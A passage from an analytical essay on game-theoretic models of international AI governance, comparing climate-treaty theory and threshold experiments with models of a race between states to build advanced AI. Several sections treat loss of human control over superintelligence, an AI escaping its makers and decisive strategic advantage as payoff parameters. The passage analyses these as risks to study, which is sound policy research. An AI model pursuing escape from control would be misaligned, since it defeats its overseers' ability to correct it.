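The argument for modest terms depends on attracting more members, so it does not carry over from climate to the model with two states. In that model, a deep treaty gives each state a payoff of 2, compared with 1.5 for no treaty. Both are willing to sign it, so relaxing it brings in nobody. At the weight of 2/9 that kept all ten countries in the climate treaty, the two states would get only about 1.7 each, losing 60 per cent of the gain from cooperating.

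They might accept this loss if they could not verify compliance with a deeper treaty, since each side gains less by cheating on a modest promise. In the version of the example with rivalry, a state that cheats on the deep treaty gets 4 instead of 2, while one that cheats on the modest treaty gets about 0.9 instead of 0.8. A shallow agreement could therefore be a sensible start for two governments that do not trust each other, as long as they later deepen it.

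The Paris Call suggests that modest terms do not guarantee wide membership either. Its signatories promised little, yet the two leading AI powers and two of the largest developers stayed out. In Harstad's model, a country loses almost nothing by joining such a treaty, so those that stayed out must have seen drawbacks that the model omits, perhaps the precedent it would set or later obligations.

Neither government has pledged to hold anything back, but the incident channel could still help if the two are in an assurance game. Suppose an AI agent from one country breaks into a computer network in the other, and the second government sees only a 40 per cent chance that its rival is showing restraint. With the payoffs in the assurance table, it will proceed. If a prompt and credible warning that the break-in was an accident raises its estimate to 60 per cent, it will hold back.

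The warning has to be credible, however, and a government that had ordered the break-in would have a strong reason to call it an accident. Governments may also hesitate to report incidents that reveal a weakness in their best systems. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would call for using the channel. If governments agreed on a list in advance, silence would be more informative, because failing to report a listed incident would break a specific promise.

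### Reviewing a technology that changes quickly

At the recent rate of growth, world emissions rise by about 4 per cent in the five years between rounds of Paris pledges. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports that every five years of emissions at current levels adds around 0.1°C to peak warming, but governments still face much the same problem at the next round. If the computing power available for AI doubled every nine months, it would grow about a hundredfold in five years, and a pledge written at the start could be irrelevant by the first review.

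In Harstad's model of agreement length, the loss from fixing terms before the facts are known rises with the square of the typical surprise, so surprises twice as large quadruple the loss. Surprises also accumulate over time. Both effects favour shorter cycles for AI. With annual reviews, the hundredfold change over a five-year cycle would shrink to about two and a half times between reviews.

Frequent reviews also bring back the hold-up problem. A developer may expect that if it finds a cheap way to make its models safer, it will be asked to do more than its rivals at the next review, so it has less reason to look for one. Reviews take time too, and if experts need eight months to assess a model that its developer replaces after six, each report will describe a model that has already been replaced.

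Commitments can also be tied to events instead of dates. Harstad shows that if an agreement's terms can depend on how things turn out, uncertainty is no longer a reason to avoid a long commitment. The Seoul commitments already work somewhat like this, because a company's duty to stop takes effect whenever its model poses too much risk. But the parties must be able to prove that the event has occurred, and under the Seoul commitments, the company that wants to release the model also judges whether it has crossed the risk threshold.

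Governments could also change what happens while a review is under way. Harstad describes agreements that begin with very tight limits, which the parties relax once they have better information. The tight starting point gives the parties a reason to prepare, though relaxing the limits repeatedly may look like backsliding. An AI version might forbid the release of models above some level of capability until a review had cleared them. Slow reviews would then delay the technology, whereas under present voluntary commitments it advances without waiting for them. But a rival that ignored the rule would gain the most during those delays, so each government would need a way to check that the other was waiting.

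## Experiments on avoiding a shared catastrophe

Governments add trade bans, tariffs and reviews to an agreement to help sustain it. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) asks whether fear of a disaster could have the same effect. In the models discussed so far, each extra tonne of emissions does a little more damage. But the climate may also have thresholds, such as the point at which the large polar ice sheets would disappear, and crossing one could do enormous damage. Barrett concludes that fear of crossing a threshold can sustain a treaty, but usually only if governments know where the threshold is.

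### A known threshold and an uncertain one

Barrett adds a catastrophe to the model in which only small coalitions form, so that every country loses X if world abatement falls short of a threshold. In the ten-country example with b = c = 1, suppose the threshold is 120 units and X is 100. If each country abates 12 units, they just avoid the catastrophe, and each gets 120 in benefits minus 72 in costs, or 48. If one country goes back to abating one unit, the amount that is best for it individually without the catastrophe, it saves nearly all of its costs but triggers the catastrophe and gets only 8.5, so it prefers to do its share.

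There is also a bad equilibrium in which each country abates one unit and gets a payoff of −90.5, because no country could sensibly make up the shortfall by itself. This is an assurance game with ten players. A treaty requiring each country to abate 12 units is enough to get them to the better outcome without any further penalty.

The loss has to be large, however. The ten countries as a group gain from avoiding the catastrophe if X is more than 2, but each will do its share only if X is at least 60.5. Between those values, they again face a prisoner's dilemma.

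Now suppose scientists know only that the threshold lies between 100 and 140 units, with every value equally likely. To rule out catastrophe, each of the ten countries would have to abate 14 units, and all would be better off if they did. But a country that cut back from 14 units to 3.5 would save 92 in costs and lose only 10.5 in benefits, plus an expected loss of about 26 because the chance of catastrophe would rise from zero to 26 per cent.

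| Expected payoff to one country if the other nine do their full share | It does its share | It does what suits it best alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold known to be 120** | 48 | 8.5 |
| **Threshold between 100 and 140** | 42 | 97.1 |

Every country faces the same temptation. If they all give in to it, total abatement falls far below 100 and the catastrophe is certain.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. If X could be anything from 50 to 150, a country that judges by averages still compares 48 with 8.5. Uncertainty about the threshold matters because a small shortfall then makes the loss only slightly more likely, instead of bringing on the whole loss as it does when the threshold is known.

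### Groups of six with a target of €120

Milinski and colleagues had already tested a game of this kind in 2008. Six players each started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds, without communicating. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost it all with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the treatment. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that a successful group's money also paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

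A player who gives €2 in every round ends up with €20 if the group reaches the target. If everyone gives nothing, each player's expected payoff is €4 when the risk is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. Only the highest risk makes the target clearly worth reaching. Even at that risk, just five of ten groups reached it, and groups facing the lower risks did worse.

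Barrett blames the failures at 90 per cent mainly on the ban on communication. He calculates that a treaty between the six players would be self-enforcing. If one pulled out, the other five would do best to contribute €84 between them, leaving the sixth to supply the last €36 and end up with €4 instead of €20. This assumes that the five can commit first, which is easier under a treaty than in a laboratory where nobody may speak.

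Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, tested communication and unequal wealth. They recruited 240 students, used the same target, and set the risk at 50 per cent. A computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In the unequal groups, it took €12 from each of three "poor" players and nothing from three "rich" ones, which left the poor with €28 each and the rich with €40. Some groups could also announce non-binding pledges twice during the game.

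| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal wealth** | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| **Unequal wealth** | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Each treatment had only ten groups, so some of these differences could be due to chance. If pledges had no effect, an improvement as large as the one in the unequal groups would occur about one time in twelve.

How much the rich players contributed helps to explain which unequal groups succeeded. In successful groups, the rich made up for their head start, and by the end rich and poor had each contributed about €20. In failed groups, the rich had contributed an average of €12.83 and the poor €18.17. Rich players in successful groups already gave more in the first round they controlled, at €3.17 compared with €2.06 in failed groups. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor agreed that the rich should contribute more during the rounds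 that players controlled, but only 62 per cent of the rich did.

Later experiments suggest that communication has limits. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication improved results by helping cooperative players persist when their group fell behind, but did not change the behavior of real free riders.

### How narrow the uncertainty must be

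Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, varied what players knew about the threshold, which neither of these experiments did. They recruited 400 students and put them in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. If a group split the cost of 150 chips equally, each member would take home €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and made a non-binding pledge.

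| What the players knew | Average pledge | Average purchase | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold 150, loss €15** | 14.7 | 15.1 | 8 of 10 |
| **Threshold 150, loss €10–20** | 14.4 | 15.6 | 10 of 10 |
| **Threshold 100–200, loss €15** | 15.8 | 7.7 | 0 of 10 |
| **Threshold 100–200, loss €10–20** | 15.5 | 8.0 | 0 of 10 |

The results match Barrett's theory closely. Uncertainty about the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. The two failures in the first row each happened because one player bought far fewer chips than pledged.

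When the threshold was uncertain, players pledged slightly more than in the other groups and then bought about half as much. They said in a questionnaire that they had made their proposals to encourage others to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg see a similar pattern in climate talks, where governments agree on an ambitious goal and then pledge too little to reach it. If an AI agreement relies on voluntary pledges, they may likewise be least reliable when the threshold is most uncertain.

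Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tried narrower ranges. Suppose a group is close to the top of the range and a player is deciding whether to buy one more chip for €1. The chip pays the player €0.05, so its net cost is €0.95, and it reduces the chance of losing €15. If the range is ten chips wide, one chip reduces that chance by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50, so the player should buy it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the reduction is worth only €0.75, so the player should not. Buying is worthwhile only if the range is narrower than 15.8 chips, or about 5 per cent on either side of 150.

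| Threshold | Value to the buyer of the last €1 chip | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **150** | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| **145–155** | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| **140–160** | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| **135–165** | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| **100–200** | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups that fell short in the second row still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. In the third row, every group suffered it. (The first and last rows match the 2012 results and probably come from the same groups, so they are not an independent replication.)

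*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* supports the finding with a separate experiment, in which groups played over several rounds and received an unexpected warning partway through. A warning that narrowed the uncertainty to within 10 per cent of the threshold raised contributions to about the level of groups that knew the threshold from the start, although the drop in catastrophes was not quite statistically significant. Narrowing it to within 30 per cent had little effect.

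The dividing line depends on the stakes, so no single percentage applies to every problem. In the chip game, the dividing line equals the loss divided by €0.95, the net cost of an expensive chip to its buyer. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, players would have reason to cooperate even if the range were 158 chips wide.

### The point at which people would lose control of AI

Governments and researchers disagree on how capable an AI system would have to be before people lost control of it, and on how much harm would follow. The theory suggests that uncertainty about the threshold harms cooperation more than uncertainty about the damage, because a government that believes in the danger may still calculate that one more advance is unlikely to cross the threshold.

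Disagreement about the harm could matter too. The players in these experiments all knew the same range of possible losses, so they had no reason to disagree about the average. Suppose that in the ten-country example with a known threshold, nine governments think X is 100 and the tenth thinks it is 20. The tenth expects a payoff of 48 if it does its share and 88.5 if it abandons it, so it will abandon it and cause a catastrophe that the other nine were willing to prevent.

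Better tests of AI systems could narrow the uncertainty about the threshold, but the experiments suggest that the benefit would come suddenly. Cutting the range from 100 chips to 20 saved no group from the loss, while cutting it further to 10 saved four groups and gave the rest a chance of avoiding it. A testing programme might therefore make scientific progress for years without changing what governments do. Barrett and Dannenberg also caution that early warnings of climate thresholds can be false or arrive too late to act on, and warnings about AI could have the same faults.

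Cooperation is easier when few states are involved, and few states lead in AI. Suppose there are two states instead of ten, and the threshold lies between 20 and 28 units, the same percentage uncertainty as before. Each state must still abate 14 units for both to be safe, but one unit covers an eighth of the range instead of a fortieth. Both states will do their full share if X is at least 104, compared with at least 520 for ten states. Two governments that both believed a loss of control would be ruinous might cooperate despite considerable uncertainty.

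This calculation assumes that restraint adds up across states, as emission cuts do. The danger from AI may instead be a weakest-link problem that depends on the most capable system anywhere. A trailing state would then add little risk by catching up to a level its rival had already reached without disaster. Only the leader's next advance would risk crossing the threshold, and how far the leader goes depends on how it weighs the harm of losing control against the benefit of winning.

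Barrett advises governments to use measures that work whatever concentration of greenhouse gases would trigger a catastrophe. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban is one precedent. An AI treaty could similarly set a limit that everyone can see, such as a cap on the compute used to train one system, and impose a large penalty for exceeding it. The penalty would give states a reason to stop at the cap even if they disagreed about where the danger began.

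### AI races with human players

No experiment with human players seems to have combined an AI race with a catastrophe that harms everyone. The closest is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). The experiment was completed by 340 people recruited online, each playing a company in a race against one other company. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The winner received a prize worth £2.

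A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the treatment. One who had chosen it half the time faced half that chance. Players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected more caution at 90 per cent than at 60, but did not find it.

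The rules of the game may explain why. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win. That choice carries a 7 per cent risk of losing everything if the maximum risk is 60 per cent, and 10 per cent if it is 90. The expected payoff is 103 units in the first case and 99 in the second, compared with 59 for a safe tie. Raising the maximum risk therefore hardly changes the incentive to choose Unsafe once.

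The odds that a player would choose Unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had just chosen it. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker, because the link between falling behind and choosing Unsafe depended on what both players had just done and was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the main analysis. These findings also came from exploratory analysis rather than tests the researchers had planned in advance.

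If players tend to match each other's risks, a government that could prove its restraint might make its rival more cautious. But an accident in this game hurts only the company that caused it, so players have no shared disaster to prevent and cannot free-ride on a rival's caution.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a richer but less controlled exercise, a series of 43 role-playing games between 2020 and 2024 in which participants acted as the United States, China and leading AI developers. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, but deception was common even after they had agreed to slow down. Races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. The findings rest on the recollections and conclusions of three facilitators, and the game is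 partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The study is therefore more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for estimating how often it would.

### Students and governments

Harstad points out that the world has had only two global climate agreements to learn from, and nobody can rerun the Kyoto talks with a different threshold. In a laboratory, researchers can change one condition and hold the rest constant. The experiments are therefore most useful for comparing treatments, which showed, for example, that cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Their success rates are weak evidence of how likely governments are to succeed.

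Students may also be more generous than states. When the threshold was uncertain, theory predicted that they would buy no chips, but they bought about eight each. Many stopped at ten, the number they could buy cheaply. Harstad notes that altruism and reciprocity are very important in daily life but often harder to observe in international policymaking. A government also answers to voters and industries, and the people who decide may have left office before any catastrophe occurs.

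But governments, unlike the students, can write a treaty, make their own promises depend on other countries joining, and penalise those that stay out. They can also negotiate for years, whereas the students in the chip game each made one proposal and one pledge before choosing.

The experiments also made cheating impossible to hide, because the computer showed everyone what each player had contributed after all of them had chosen. Governments would have comparable information about one another's AI programmes only if they could verify it.

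## Models of a race between states to build advanced AI

In models of climate agreements, countries choose how much to cut emissions but don't compete for a prize. Models of an AI race add a prize for whoever builds the most powerful system first, and assume that hurrying makes a disaster more likely. Early models focus on how much risk rivals would take, and later ones on whether two governments that understood the danger would stop.

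### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that most later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30 per cent risk of disaster.

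The maximum capability, μ, determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by skipping safety precautions. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. This seldom changes who wins if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but if they range only from 0 to 0.5, a team that takes no precautions can beat any team that takes full precautions.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

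Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard must choose s − 0.3 to catch up. The laggard's expected payoff is s − 0.3 if it wins and (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. These payoffs are equal when s = 0.3/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the laggard to overtake. The leader therefore chooses 0.3 at full enmity (e = 1), with a 70 per cent risk of disaster, and 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5, with a 40 per cent risk.

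A close race is therefore most dangerous when everyone can see that it is close. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with full enmity.

| Risk of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, capability 0–1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, capability 0–2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, capability 0–4** | 0% | 8% | 23% |
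| **Five teams, capability 0–1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Five teams, capability 0–2** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, capability 0–4** | 20% | 33% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more risk. A team that cuts corners is worse off only when it would have won anyway, which happens half the time with two equal teams and a fifth of the time with five. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the biggest risks, but win only if all the others are weak too. If capabilities range from 0 to 8, the risk is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 1.6 per cent with five.

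The finding that information raises risk also has exceptions. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each knows both. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects. They also note that secrecy can make some races safer but makes agreements harder to reach. Climate negotiators don't face this dilemma, since a country that learns its neighbour's emissions has no new reason to emit more.

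### Luck, laggards and safer technology

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one state's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1 and a 98 per cent chance if m is 20. When m is higher, a state gains more by cutting corners on safety, so the race is usually more dangerous.

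Luck also weakens the argument for secrecy. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and harder if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the added danger from close races outweighs the reduced danger from uneven ones only when races are very decisive. In their main example, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy once m, the measure of decisiveness, passes 6. At that level, a lead of 0.2 gives a 77 per cent chance of winning.

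Soviet boasts about long-range missiles in 1957 illustrate the danger of secrecy. American officials could not check the claims, believed they were behind, and hurried. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, illustrates the opposite danger, because a public Soviet success in a close contest made the Americans speed up. These cases show how the model might work, but they do not test it, because they were chosen to fit it.

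In one extension, a state that loses the race may still cause an accident while testing its own system, so overall safety can depend on both states. Each state's caution then partly benefits its rival, as emission cuts do, which creates a problem close to free-riding. If both states contribute equally to overall safety, enmity is total and neither knows its own capability, each may choose half the level of safety it would choose if only the winner's conduct mattered.

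*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which each state can, in every period, deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, tends to wait, so the danger rises if it catches up. A hostile laggard that is only slightly behind will risk deploying early, and the danger falls if it catches up. Export controls that keep a hostile rival just behind the leader could therefore leave it in the most dangerous position.

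Making technology safer can also increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a state could deploy a powerful system with a 25 per cent risk of disaster or a weaker one with a 2 per cent risk, and chooses the weaker one. If researchers reduce the powerful system's risk to 10 per cent, the state may switch to it, raising the risk of disaster from 2 to 10 per cent. After the switch, further safety improvements to the powerful system would make everyone safer.

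### When racing stops being the best reply

All these models assume that someone will build advanced AI. A treaty depends on whether a government would hold back if its rival did. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, find that this depends on a single comparison. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

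In one model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. Each has an even chance of being first if both choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If one or both accelerate, each country also suffers a harm, c, which represents loss of control, misuse or war. Accelerating alone raises a country's expected payoff from the race by (½ − x)(A − B) but also brings the harm c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than c, and in an assurance game if it is smaller.

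In this example, A is 10, B is 2 and x is ¼, so the gain is 2. Each cell below gives the payoffs to countries 1 and 2 when c is 1, followed in brackets by their payoffs when c is 3.

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 (6, 6) | 3, 7 (1, 5) |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 7, 3 (5, 1) | 5, 5 (3, 3) |

If the cost is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, even though each would get 6 if both held back and only 5 if both accelerated. If the cost is 3, a country that accelerates alone gets 5 instead of 6, so neither wants to abandon joint restraint. But if one accelerates, the other does better by accelerating too, because it gets 3 instead of 1.

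In this model, a country that knows its rival will accelerate won't hold back, however high the cost, because it would bear the full cost either way. A higher cost does reduce how much trust a country needs before it holds back. In the example, a country holds back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above 2/c, where c is the cost. This threshold is 67 per cent at a cost of 3 and 20 per cent at a cost of 10. At a cost of 1, it exceeds 100 per cent, so the country never holds back.

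One sceptical government can undo cooperation, as with a catastrophic climate threshold. If one country puts the cost at 10 and the other at 1, and each knows the other's view, both will accelerate. Abraham and colleagues expect countries to keep accelerating until they can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, Root (2026) also finds that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

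In the RAND model, states moving at the baseline pace are still racing, but more slowly. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, considers states that could agree not to build superintelligence at all. A state that builds it alone either wins the race or loses control of it, while a state that joins a pause keeps what it has. If losing control would be as bad as winning would be good, building alone is more attractive than pausing until the risk of losing control reaches 50 per cent. If losing control would be nine times as bad, that threshold falls to 10 per cent.

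In the essay's model, the dividing line does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, but a state that fears losing more needs more trust in its rival before it will pause. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing the race −1 and losing control −20, with a 10 per cent risk of losing control. A state will pause if it sees at least a 45 per cent chance that its rival will. If losing the race is worth −5, that threshold rises to 71 per cent.

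### How decisive victory would be

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, but argue that this advantage makes the race self-defeating. A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the builder's data centres first. A system able to defeat a great power would also threaten its maker if it escaped control. Even a controlled system would give a few people enormous power over their own country. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

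Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 1 for a joint race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will, so they think a treaty could work with imperfect verification. But this threshold is low because they assume that joint restraint is worth five times as much as racing alone.

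In one worked example, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally disastrous. The United States therefore builds, and would hold back only if an agreement brought the chance of China building below 10 per cent.

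The argument is also incomplete, because showing that a race is dangerous does not show that it is an assurance game. States in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint to a joint race. In an assurance game, they must also prefer joint restraint to racing alone. Whether they do depends partly on the chance of losing control, on which Katzke and Futerman take no position. The risk of concentrated power may not deter a leader who expects to hold that power.

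Others doubt that the winner's advantage would be decisive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) as an important challenge to that assumption. Katzke and Futerman themselves write that a decisive advantage would require a leap in military power too sudden for rivals to match or interrupt, and that the new system would have to overcome nuclear deterrence.

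If victory is less decisive, states have less reason to race. In the RAND example, if the second country to reach AGI gets a payoff of 8 instead of 2, the gain from accelerating alone falls from 2 to 0.5, and a loss of 1 is enough to create an assurance game. But some of the danger also shrinks, since a rival that does not fear domination has less reason to start a war. Doubts about whether victory would be decisive therefore strengthen the case for restraint only if they reduce the prize more than the danger.

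### Four worlds for a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues put most of these considerations into one model, published in May 2026. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. Their best choices depend on four quantities:

- the capability gap, which is how far ahead the frontrunner is
- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes all)
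- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, which both states suffer whoever causes it
- technological uncertainty, σ, which determines how easily luck can overcome a lead

For each state, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and loss of control is worth −C. A state that pauses takes full precautions. A state that races moves faster but has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins.

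Suppose the states are equal, the winner takes all and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning safely. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent, but 15 per cent of those wins end in catastrophe. Racing alone therefore has a higher expected value than pausing unless C is above about 1.6.

Pausing is much harder to justify if the rival is already racing. A state that pauses alone cuts its chance of winning to 18 per cent, and because the rival will probably win, the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15 to about 12 per cent. The state will pause only if C, the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning, is above about 8.9.

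The table uses the paper's formulas to show the four worlds that result. In the last column, the frontrunner has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| World | What the states do | Range of C, equal states | Range of C, clear frontrunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preemption** | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| **Trust** | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
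| **Subversion** | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| **Safe Harmony** | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Subversion resembles the gamble that a hostile laggard takes in the model by Stafford and colleagues. The frontrunner has room to be careful, but the laggard can win only by taking a risk. When there is a clear frontrunner, a moratorium therefore depends mainly on persuading the state that is behind.

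When the winner takes all, a C of 1.6 means loss of control is worse than defeat by 1.6 times the difference between defeat and victory. A government that thinks defeat would be almost as bad as extinction sets C near zero and races. Armstrong and colleagues made the same assumption about teams with full enmity, which is one reason their model looks much bleaker.

Restraint is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. If W is 0.7, equal states enter the Trust world at a C of 0.8 and Safe Harmony at 5.9. Greater uncertainty also makes restraint easier, because a state that races is less sure of winning. If σ is 0.2 and the winner takes all, the two thresholds for C are 0.8 and 2.2.

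The 15 per cent figure is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues cite median estimates of about 5 per cent for human extinction, and surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on that scale. If racing carries a 5 per cent risk, equal states need a C of 2.9 instead of 1.6 before joint restraint is stable. The 2.9 figure assumes that the lower risk comes with a smaller gain in speed. If the gain in speed stayed the same, the threshold would be 6.8.

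The model also defines a pause generously. If both states pause, one of them still wins the race and builds superintelligence, with no risk of losing control. This is closer to a race with perfect precautions than to a prohibition. The model doesn't cover a government that doubts any pause could make the technology safe, which would need a separate calculation.

Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports building it. Their affiliation matters less for the paper's algebra, which anyone can check, than for its claim that governments increasingly fear losing control. The evidence for that claim includes the institute's own 2023 open letter, opinion polls, and a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed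 the same year. But polls do not measure what governments believe, and Abraham and colleagues point to a July 2025 White House plan that stresses national leadership in AI.

Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently seems limited. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the paper, they distinguish whether today's conditions allow a moratorium from whether conditions that allow one can exist.

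### How the payoffs differ from those of climate change

The comparison between AI and climate coordination is less one-sided than Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects a race, has suggested. In 2024 he asked how climate treaties had gone and called climate "a dramatically easier problem" (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*).

The temptation to defect is worse in an AI race than in a climate agreement. In the ten-country climate example, a country that stops cutting emissions has a net gain of 3, but it gains nothing from the others' loss and would benefit if they cut more. In the RAND example, a country that accelerates alone raises its expected winnings by 2 and lowers its rival's by 2. The defector may also gain lasting power over the state that held back.

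Fear is an additional motive in an AI race. In the climate game, cutting emissions lowers a country's payoff by 3 whether or not its partners also cut. But a state that holds back from AI while its rival races may lose its independence. Even a government with no wish to dominate anyone may therefore race because it cannot be sure its rival will hold back.

On the other hand, a state that defects by taking a 15 per cent risk of losing control of superintelligence faces all of that risk itself, however many other countries face it too. A country in the climate example suffers only a tenth of the damage it causes, so it has little selfish reason to stop. Evidence that the AI risk is real could therefore change a selfish government's choice, while better climate science often leaves such a government free to wait for others to act.

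*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an unsigned essay, is more pessimistic. It describes climate change as a prisoner's dilemma that becomes an assurance game as damage accumulates, because defecting becomes less rewarding and countries have many chances to respond to one another. It argues that AGI offers no similar way out of the dilemma because using AI does not deplete it, the first to build AGI may lock in an advantage, and rivals cannot see a lead or a hidden safety failure the way they can see a collapsing fishery.

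The essay is too optimistic about climate. Suppose damage in the ten-country example doubles, so that each country's cut is worth 2 to every country. Cutting still costs 4, so every country prefers to leave it to others. If a cut becomes worth 5 to every country, each will make it whatever the others do. Growing damage of this kind turns a prisoner's dilemma directly into a game that requires no trust. An assurance game requires something more, such as the known catastrophic threshold in Barrett's model or a trade ban.

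It may also be too pessimistic about AI. Its payoff table assumes that a state does best by racing while its rival does not, which is the point in dispute. The essay acknowledges that the racer benefits only if it can keep control of the AI, and that convincing evidence that it cannot would turn the dilemma into an assurance game. That is the same condition as a high c in the RAND model. Rivals will also make many decisions about chips and training before anyone finishes, so they may have chances to respond to one another.

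The essay's comparison with nuclear weapons is more persuasive. A country that suffers a nuclear attack can still retaliate, and its rivals can detect its nuclear tests. A state that loses a race to superintelligence might have no way to retaliate, and may not have known how close its rival was. If a government doubts that its own AI is dangerous, the risk of building it will deter that government less than an enemy's missiles would.

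*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) ranks the governance of transformative AI as a more severe coordination failure than climate change, using an index built on five conditions. One condition is that defecting always leaves a player better off than cooperating, so the ranking is of little help in deciding whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma.

### AI safety as a public good

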